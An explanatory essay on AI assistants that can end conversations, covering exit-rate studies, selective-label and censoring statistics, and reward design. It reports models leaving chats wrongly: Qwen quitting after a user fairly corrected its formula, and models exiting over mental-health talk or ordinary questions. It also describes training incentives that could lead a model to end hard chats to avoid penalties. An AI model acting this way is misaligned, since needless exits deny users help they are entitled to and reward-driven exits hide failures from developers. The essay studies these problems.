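Ensign and colleagues measured how often models choose to leave a conversation. Ensign was an Anthropic fellow and Fish works at the company, so this isn't independent research, but they published their code and data. They gave three open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-2b and GLM-4-32B, real conversations from WildChat and from ShareGPT, a collection of chats that people had shared online. Each model answered every user message and could leave in one of three ways, which the researchers tested separately:

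- It could call a tool.
- It could write the word SWITCHCONVERSATION.
- It could answer a "well-being check", a message inserted after its reply that asked whether it wanted to continue or switch to a new conversation.

The models left between 0.28% and 32% of conversations, depending on the model and the method. Leaving did not close the chat, and the prompts included this information. The rates might be different if leaving cut off a real user.

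Ensign and colleagues think these rates are too high. The models were continuing conversations in which ChatGPT had written the earlier replies, and they left up to four times as often when those replies came from a different model. The researchers couldn't fully explain this. The well-being check also caused false exits. Qwen preferred to leave at 8,319 points in the WildChat conversations, and 1,852 of these (22%) were misunderstandings. For example, Qwen sometimes treated the check as text to translate when the user had been asking for translations, or mistook it for a document the user had forgotten to attach.

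After correcting for both problems, the researchers estimate a real rate of 0.06% to 7%, or 600 to 70,000 endings per million conversations. This range is only a rough guide, because the factor of four is the largest overestimate they found and the 22% comes from one model and one method.

Asking a model as small as this Qwen model to confirm that it wants to leave is a poor safeguard. Doing so caught only 3 of the 1,852 false exits, or 166 when the model reasoned before answering.

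The same researchers also built BailBench, a test of 1,630 single-message requests that might lead a model to leave the conversation. The median exit rate was 1.7% for OpenAI's models, 2.2% for Anthropic's and 3.9% for open models. These figures don't predict how often Claude will use Anthropic's feature, because about 90% of the requests concern harmful tasks. The test also leaves out abusive users, since it doesn't include longer conversations.

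### Leaving without refusing, and leaving by mistake

An exit could give a developer information that a refusal doesn't. In up to 13% of the real conversations, depending on the model and method, the model left without refusing anything. Jailbreaks made refusals rarer but often made exits more common. On BailBench, two jailbroken Qwen models left without refusing in up to 34% of cases, compared with 0% to 2% without the jailbreak.

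Those percentages are partly estimates. When a model leaves by calling the tool or writing the special word, it may write nothing else, so nobody can see whether it would have refused. For these two methods, Ensign and colleagues ran each request with and without the exit and multiplied the results:

P(leaves without refusing) ≈ P(doesn't refuse) × P(leaves)

The formula assumes that refusing and leaving are independent for any given request. Suppose a model refuses a request half the time and leaves half the time. The formula gives 25%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 0%, if the model leaves only when it would have refused, to 50%, if it leaves only when it would have complied.

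Many exits that weren't misunderstandings were still bad for users. Qwen sometimes left after a user had correctly pointed out its mistake. When asked why, it wrote that ending the chat would keep the user from relying on inaccurate information. A model's explanation of its own behaviour may be wrong, but whatever the reason, the invoice user would lose the chat after writing "It leaves out 31 March", which told the model exactly what it needed to fix the formula.

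Models also left conversations in which people wrote in capitals, discussed their mental health or just complained of writer's block. Some left when users asked about an ordinary bodily function, and leaving could make those users feel ashamed of asking. Anthropic's instruction to use the tool only as a last resort should prevent most of these exits. Ensign and colleagues note that the instruction may also prevent some exits that concern for welfare would justify.

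They also suggest options short of ending the conversation. The assistant could pause a chat for a while, with longer pauses after repeated abuse, or not reply until the user changes the subject or calms down. They warn that a model that sees an exit tool in its instructions may start to expect abuse and trust users less. Another risk they list is that training a model to be helpful might teach it to stop showing the signs of distress that the feature is meant to respond to.

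### What newer models write to abusive users

*How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight more recent models on the kind of conversation that BailBench leaves out. A simulated user began with a harmless request, such as help with code or a plan, and became frustrated, then insulting, then abusive over five messages. Each model had 48 of these conversations, half in English and half in Chinese. Three other models classified the replies. The table shows the results for the fifth and most abusive message.

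| Model | Said it would not continue | Said help was still available | Did some work on a task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 31% | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31% | 44% | 25% |
| Qwen3 Max | 27% | 50% | 33% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21% | 52% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 100% | 17% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0% | 100% | 15% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 83% | 79% |
| Grok 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 92% |

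The first column counts only replies that refused to continue and gave no way to resume. With 48 conversations per model, a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%.

Both Claude models always said they were still available, but they seldom did any work in that reply. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5 usually kept working and often also objected to the insults. For a user who is rude but still needs the formula, whether the assistant keeps working probably matters more than whether it says goodbye. The last column may be somewhat unreliable, because the judges saw only the final message and reply and may not always have known what the task was.

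The models did not refuse to continue in any of their first three replies, but they did in 4 of 384 fourth replies and 62 of 384 fifth replies. Guey and colleagues also ran some conversations in which the user stayed frustrated but never became insulting. The models refused to continue in 1 of 64 of these, compared with 11 of 96 abusive conversations on the same tasks. This is consistent with Anthropic's distinction between frustration and cruelty, although the two sets of messages also differed in other ways.

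The models couldn't end any of these chats. They had no exit tool, and the researchers sent the fifth message even if the model had already said it was finished. This happened in four conversations, and the model again refused to continue in only one of them. The zeros for Claude therefore don't show how often it would use the real feature.

There is much less public evidence from the live product. When Anthropic launched the feature, a reporter tried to trigger it and Claude "just kept chatting", according to The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users*. Claude may have been following its instruction to leave only as a last resort, or it may have been too reluctant to leave, and one attempt isn't enough to tell which.

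Anthropic said at launch that the vast majority of users would never notice the feature, but in its announcement it didn't say how many chats had been ended, how many were ended by mistake, or how many feedback reports were sent afterwards. Feedback from surprised users can reveal individual mistakes but, like ratings, can't show how common mistakes are.

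## How ending a conversation changes the data a developer receives

Anthropic calls Claude's ability to end chats an "ongoing experiment". What the company can learn from it depends on the records that closed chats leave. There doesn't seem to be a published study comparing user feedback with and without such a feature, so for now its effect can only be inferred. Statisticians have studied similar gaps in data from courts and hospitals, and machine-learning researchers have studied how a reward for stopping changes a model, but nobody has tested their results on chats that an assistant closed. The chat numbers in the examples here are invented.

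### What goes missing

Suppose the invoice user writes "It leaves out 31 March", and the assistant closes the chat by mistake instead of fixing the formula. The log still contains the request, the faulty formula and the correction, so the developer can train on the correction. But the log has no second formula or user reaction to one, so it doesn't show whether the model could have used the correction to fix the formula.

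The loss is greater if the user swears first and explains afterwards. Someone who has just noticed a wrong total may write "this is useless garbage" and only then look for the cause. If the chat closes after the insult, the developer learns that the user was unhappy but never receives the explanation about 31 March. Late messages often contain this kind of detail. In the longer chats that Liu and colleagues labelled, nearly every message from the fifth onwards contained feedback.

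Some of the missing material turns up in a new chat, where the user can make the same complaint again. A developer that links the two chats loses little information, but one that keeps them apart for privacy won't know they came from the same user. Other users will leave, and a person who thinks the assistant punished them for a fair complaint may not want to fill in a form about it.

### What an ending adds

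When an assistant ends a chat, the developer can see that the assistant ended it and at which message, whereas a chat that was abandoned doesn't show why it stopped. This makes some failed exchanges much easier to find. If the assistant ends 500 chats out of a million and 50 of those endings are mistakes, a developer who reads the ended chats will find a mistake in one of every ten. Without the feature, the same 50 conversations would be scattered among the million. But this only helps developers find failures that lead the assistant to end the chat, and most wrong formulas, for example, don't.

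The closing screen also invites feedback, an invitation that users who leave on their own don't see. In Anthropic's design, "Give feedback" appears next to "Start new chat". A user who still needs the formula will presumably press "Start new chat".

If a user retries a message after the model ends the conversation, the developer can get a second response to compare with the ending. If the user resends the message unchanged and the model answers it, the developer has a pair of responses to the same request, which preference training requires. If the user rewords the message first, the comparison is less fair because the responses are to different requests. Retrying a harmful request until the model complies produces the same kind of record, so a developer who always treated the later response as better would train the model to comply with harmful requests.

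Ending a hostile chat also stops it from producing more bad training data. Users sometimes praise a model for going along with an improper request. If the chat closes after a user's third attempt, the user can't succeed on the tenth and praise the model for it. But the safety team then sees fewer examples of how the model behaves under sustained pressure, and would have to get them from paid testers or simulated users.

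### Selective labels

The missing records differ from the rest, so counting records won't show whether the developer gains or loses information. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with bail. The court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them. Similarly, a shop that rejects a suspicious card payment never learns whether the customer was honest.

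De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, put the problem in symbols. A developer wants to estimate

P(Y = 1 | X)

the probability of an outcome Y given the recorded facts X. The data only allow an estimate of

P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1)

where D = 1 means that somebody made the decision that lets the outcome be seen.

A developer can see whether an assistant's next answer solves the user's problem only if the assistant continues the chat. If the assistant closes most chats with angry users, the developer sees results only for the angry users it stayed with, who may have been the easiest to help. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes the general problem that evaluation data come from the same decision system people want to improve.

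A developer who measures user satisfaction only in chats that continued could overestimate it. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) show a similar effect with maths problems in *Knowing When to Quit*, where they let a model stop partway through a solution that seemed likely to fail. On a set of hard problems, the small model Phi-3 normally got 16% right. When it gave up on 90% of them, it got 64% of the rest right. Its accuracy on the problems it finished was four times as high, but it solved only about 6 out of 100 problems instead of 16.

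### Informative censoring

A related problem occurs when researchers follow cases over time and lose track of some, which statisticians call censoring. Censoring is informative when the reason a case drops out is connected to the outcome. *A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology* gives the example of studies that measure how long patients stay on a drug. A patient whose treatment isn't working may move to another hospital and disappear from the data, perhaps shortly before stopping the drug. If the study assumes that such patients are like those who remained in the data, it will overestimate how long patients stay on the drug.

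Correcting for dropout can noticeably change the results. *Inverse‐Intensity‐Weighted Generalized Estimating Equations With Irregularly Measured Longitudinal Data and Informative Dropout* reanalyses STAR*D, a large American depression trial, and finds higher average symptom scores after the correction.

A developer might measure how many users have a working answer by their fifth message. If the assistant closes the chats that are going worst, the chats that reach a fifth message will look better than the full set would have. Users who leave cause the same bias, and did so long before assistants could end chats. But the developer can test how likely its model was to close a given chat, while it can't easily find out how likely a given user was to leave.

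### Correcting with weights, and where that fails

The correction for who rates works here too, with the chance that the chat continues in place of the rating rate:

weight = 1 / probability that the chat continues

A developer might want to know how often the next answer would fix the problem in 1,000 chats where the user has complained three times.

| User's tone | Chats | Chance the assistant continues | Continued chats | Problem fixed | Weight | Weighted fixes |
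| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Civil | 600 | 100% | 600 | 480 | 1 | 480 |
| Rude | 300 | 20% | 60 | 24 | 5 | 120 |
| Abusive | 100 | 0% | 0 | unknown | none | unknown |

The next answer fixed the problem in 504 of the 660 continued chats, or 76%. Weighting counts each continued chat with a rude user five times, because it also represents four that the assistant closed. The weighted result is 600 fixes in 900 chats, or 67%.

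The method doesn't work for the 100 abusive users. Their weight would be 1 / 0, and there is no continued chat to apply it to. The true rate for all 1,000 chats could be anywhere from 60%, if none of those users' problems could have been fixed, to 70%, if all of them could. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) calls such gaps "blind spots". More data won't remove them as long as the assistant always ends this kind of chat.

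De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest filling such gaps with expert judgement, by assuming that experts are right when they nearly always make the same decision about a type of case. Here that would mean treating the 100 chats as beyond help, which gives 60%. On real calls to a child-abuse hotline, the method made almost no difference, because there were few calls that staff were nearly certain to screen out. The assumption is riskier for a language model, which can make the same mistake every time. Qwen, for example, kept treating a question about its well-being as text to translate.

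Even for the rude users, the weights are right only if the 60 continued chats resemble the 240 closed ones. Su, Seaman and Yiu (2022), in *Sensitivity analysis for calibrated inverse probability-of-censoring weighted estimators under non-ignorable dropout*, point out that the data can't verify such an assumption, and recommend testing how much the result depends on it. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) does this by assuming a limit on how far the unseen cases differ from the seen ones. If the developer assumes that the fix rate in the 240 closed chats is within 20 percentage points of the 40% it observed, the overall rate for civil and rude users is between 61% and 72%. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) still gives an exact estimate only if every kind of case has some minimum chance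 of being seen and chance alone decides which of two otherwise identical cases goes missing.

A developer is in a better position than someone studying judges. A judge may notice things in the courtroom that no dataset records, but the assistant decides from text that the developer also has. The developer could run the same chat 100 times, count how often the model closes it, and give that chat its own weight instead of one for all rude users. Between two runs of the same chat, only chance decides. (With the well-being check that Ensign and colleagues tried, reruns aren't even necessary, because the model's output probabilities show how likely it was to leave.)

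That deals with most of the hidden differences, but not with conversations that are always or almost always closed. If all 100 runs end in a closure, the chance of continuing may be anywhere from 0% to about 3%. Even at 3%, each continued chat would have to represent about 33 chats, so a single unusual one could distort the estimate.

### One million chats

In a million chats with the same rates as the earlier ratings example, 10% of users are unhappy, and 8% of unhappy users and 2% of happy ones leave a rating. The developer gets 8,000 thumbs-downs and 18,000 thumbs-ups, so 30.8% of the ratings are negative.

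The developer then lets the assistant end chats. The assistant ends 500, all with unhappy users, and 50 of them by mistake. About 40 of the 500 users would otherwise have pressed thumbs-down. The developer loses those ratings and instead receives any reports that users send from the closing screen. The table counts each report as a thumbs-down and assumes that all 500 users are equally likely to send one.

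| Share of cut-off users who report | Negative share of all ratings | Reports about the 50 mistakes | Reports about the other 450 | Mistakes nobody reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 30.7% | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 2% | 30.7% | 1 | 9 | 49 |
| 10% | 30.8% | 5 | 45 | 45 |
| 40% | 31.2% | 20 | 180 | 30 |

With about 26,000 ratings, chance can move the negative share by up to 0.6 percentage points either way. So the overall figure can't show whether the users who were cut off all kept quiet or 40% of them complained. It would also look normal if mistaken endings doubled.

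The data from the 50 users changes much more. If each of them would have written two more corrections, the developer loses 100 corrections and, if 10% of the users file a report, gets five reports. Five reports are too few to show which kinds of fair complaint the model tends to mistake for abuse, even though a careful report may be worth several messages saying "that's wrong".

Reports have the same bias as ratings if wrongly cut-off users and abusive users report at different rates. Suppose a model ends 500 conversations, 50 by mistake and 450 because the user was abusive, so the true error rate is 10%. If 40% of the wrongly cut-off users and 4% of the abusive ones report the ending, the developer gets 20 valid reports and 18 invalid ones, which suggests that more than half of the endings are mistakes. If the rates are instead 4% and 20%, the developer gets 2 valid reports and 90 invalid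 ones, which suggests that about 2% are.

### What the model earns for leaving

Endings can also affect future data by changing the model. In reinforcement learning, a developer either gives a closed chat a score, r_end, or leaves it out of training. The model gets the highest reward by ending the chat whenever

r_end > expected reward of continuing

Davidov and colleagues derive this rule for models that can stop partway through an answer. It should also apply to whole chats, though a user's next message is harder to predict than the next step of a proof.

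Suppose a model earns +1 if it continues a chat and solves the problem, −1 if it continues and fails, and r_end if it ends the chat. If p is the chance of success, continuing earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, so the model should end the chat when p is below (1 + r_end) / 2.

| Score for ending (r_end) | The model ends the chat when its chance of success is below |
| --- | --- |
| +0.5 | 75% |
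| 0 | 50% |
| −0.5 | 25% |
| −0.9 | 5% |

Scoring an ended chat as 0 leads the model to end the chat on a user who has a 40% chance of getting a working formula, so the score is not neutral. *TIAR* (2026) makes the same point about models that may answer "I don't know", and proposes scoring that answer by the question's difficulty, from +1 when every attempt fails to −1 when every attempt succeeds. To score endings this way, a developer would have to estimate the chance of success by trying several continuations of the same chat. That is impossible with a live user, so the developer would need a simulated one.

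Scoring an ended conversation as 0 can be even less neutral if the developer scores every message separately. *DERAIL* (2020) includes two tiny test tasks for programs that may stop early, one that gives +1 for every step and one that gives −1. A program that values stopping at 0 will prolong the first task and end the second as soon as it can. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) found the same pattern in simulated navigation tasks. With positive rewards, the programs always ran until time was up, and in one task negative rewards made them finish sooner but succeed less often. An assistant that loses a point each time a user writes "that's wrong" would likewise have a reason to end the chat before the user can write it again.

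Penalizing a model for ending conversations makes it stay in all but the most hopeless ones. But if the reward also depends on pleasing the user, the model may get the highest reward by giving in when a user wants help with a crime. A heavy penalty for leaving would strengthen that incentive, so the developer would need to score harmful answers low enough that refusing and leaving both get a higher reward.

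Leaving closed chats out of training can still teach a model to close them. Cursor's Composer learned to make invalid requests because Cursor was discarding the examples that contained them. If continuing a difficult chat usually earns −0.5, training makes continuing less likely, and ending the chat therefore becomes more likely. The developer could avoid this by comparing continuations only with other continuations of the same chat, so that training makes some more likely and others less likely. The model would then have no incentive to leave, but it would also never learn that a particular ending was a mistake.

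The expected reward of continuing isn't fixed either. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained models that could attempt a problem or give a safe answer that always earned a reward. One small model could attempt school maths problems or say "I don't know", and it got 70% of its attempts right. At that rate, attempting earns more on average as long as "I don't know" earns less than 70% of the reward for a correct answer. Across all their tasks, when attempting earned more at the start of a run, the model never ended up almost always choosing the safe option. When the safe option earned slightly more, the result depended on whether the model improved before it stopped trying.

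An assistant that ends difficult chats could have the same problem. It would get less practice with angry users and stay bad at helping them, so ending the chat would keep producing better results than continuing. Its developer would see fewer and fewer of the chats needed to notice this.

Developers can use the size of the reward as a control. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" can greatly reduce wrong answers without much loss of performance, especially in larger models. Anthropic didn't say in its announcement whether or how training scores an ended conversation. Claude is instructed to leave only as a last resort, which should counteract too high a score, but training could also make it follow that instruction less closely.

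### Finding the mistaken endings

The most direct remedy is for people to read ended chats. At five minutes each, 500 chats would take one person about a week. A company with 50,000 ended chats could read a random 400 of them and estimate the share ended by mistake to within about 3 percentage points. The model could still end chats, so the feature would keep its purpose. Users would lose some privacy, because a stranger may read a chat they never reported, and reviewers would have to read a lot of abuse. Reviewers can judge whether an ending followed the rules, but they can't know what the user would have written next.

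The developer could also have the model record a reason for each ending, such as "user repeated a harmful request". This has almost no effect on users and helps sort the endings before anyone reads them, but the reasons aren't reliable. When Ensign and colleagues asked Qwen about an ending, it once answered that it didn't want to talk to other users either, but it didn't produce that answer consistently when they asked again in the same context. They got better results from a separate classifier that checked for known causes of mistakes, such as a request for a translation, although they don't consider it good enough for a live product. If training rewarded reasons that reviewers approve of, the model would learn to write those reasons regardless of what prompted the ending.

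An appeal button would let the invoice user write "I was only correcting the formula", which gives the developer a report and an explanation, but abusive users can press it too. If 40% of the 50 wrongly cut-off users appeal and 20% of the other 450 do, the developer gets 20 valid appeals and 90 invalid ones. Reopening the chat automatically would send the model back to an abusive user in most cases, which defeats the purpose of ending chats. A person could check each appeal first, but someone who needs the total today won't wait and will probably start a new chat.

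A developer can learn what would have happened next only by delaying some endings at random. When the assistant decides to end a chat, the system could let a randomly chosen 10% of these chats continue for a few more messages. Every kind of ended chat would then have at least a 10% chance of continuing, so the weights would work again, with each delayed chat counting as ten. The payments company Stripe has used this idea against fraud. Manapat's *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models* explains that adding randomness to a live system lets a company evaluate its current model correctly and collect unbiased data to train the next one.

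With 500 endings, about 50 chats would continue, perhaps 5 of them wrongly judged and 45 abusive. With so few mistakes in the sample, the estimate of total mistakes could easily fall anywhere between 10 and 90, when the true number is 50. Continuing ten times as many chats would put the error rate at 10%, give or take 2.5 percentage points, but it would keep the model in about 450 abusive conversations it had tried to leave. That is hard to justify for a company that built the feature in case its model can suffer. A different model could take over for the extra messages, but then the data would describe that model's answers.

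Lakkaraju and colleagues' contraction method suggests a gentler approach. Some judges release more people than others, so the lenient judges' cases show what happens to defendants whom stricter judges would have jailed. A developer could similarly give some users a version of the assistant that is slower to end chats, and look at what happens in conversations that the stricter version would have closed. The slower version must still end some chats, so the developer can't learn how the chats that both versions close would have continued.
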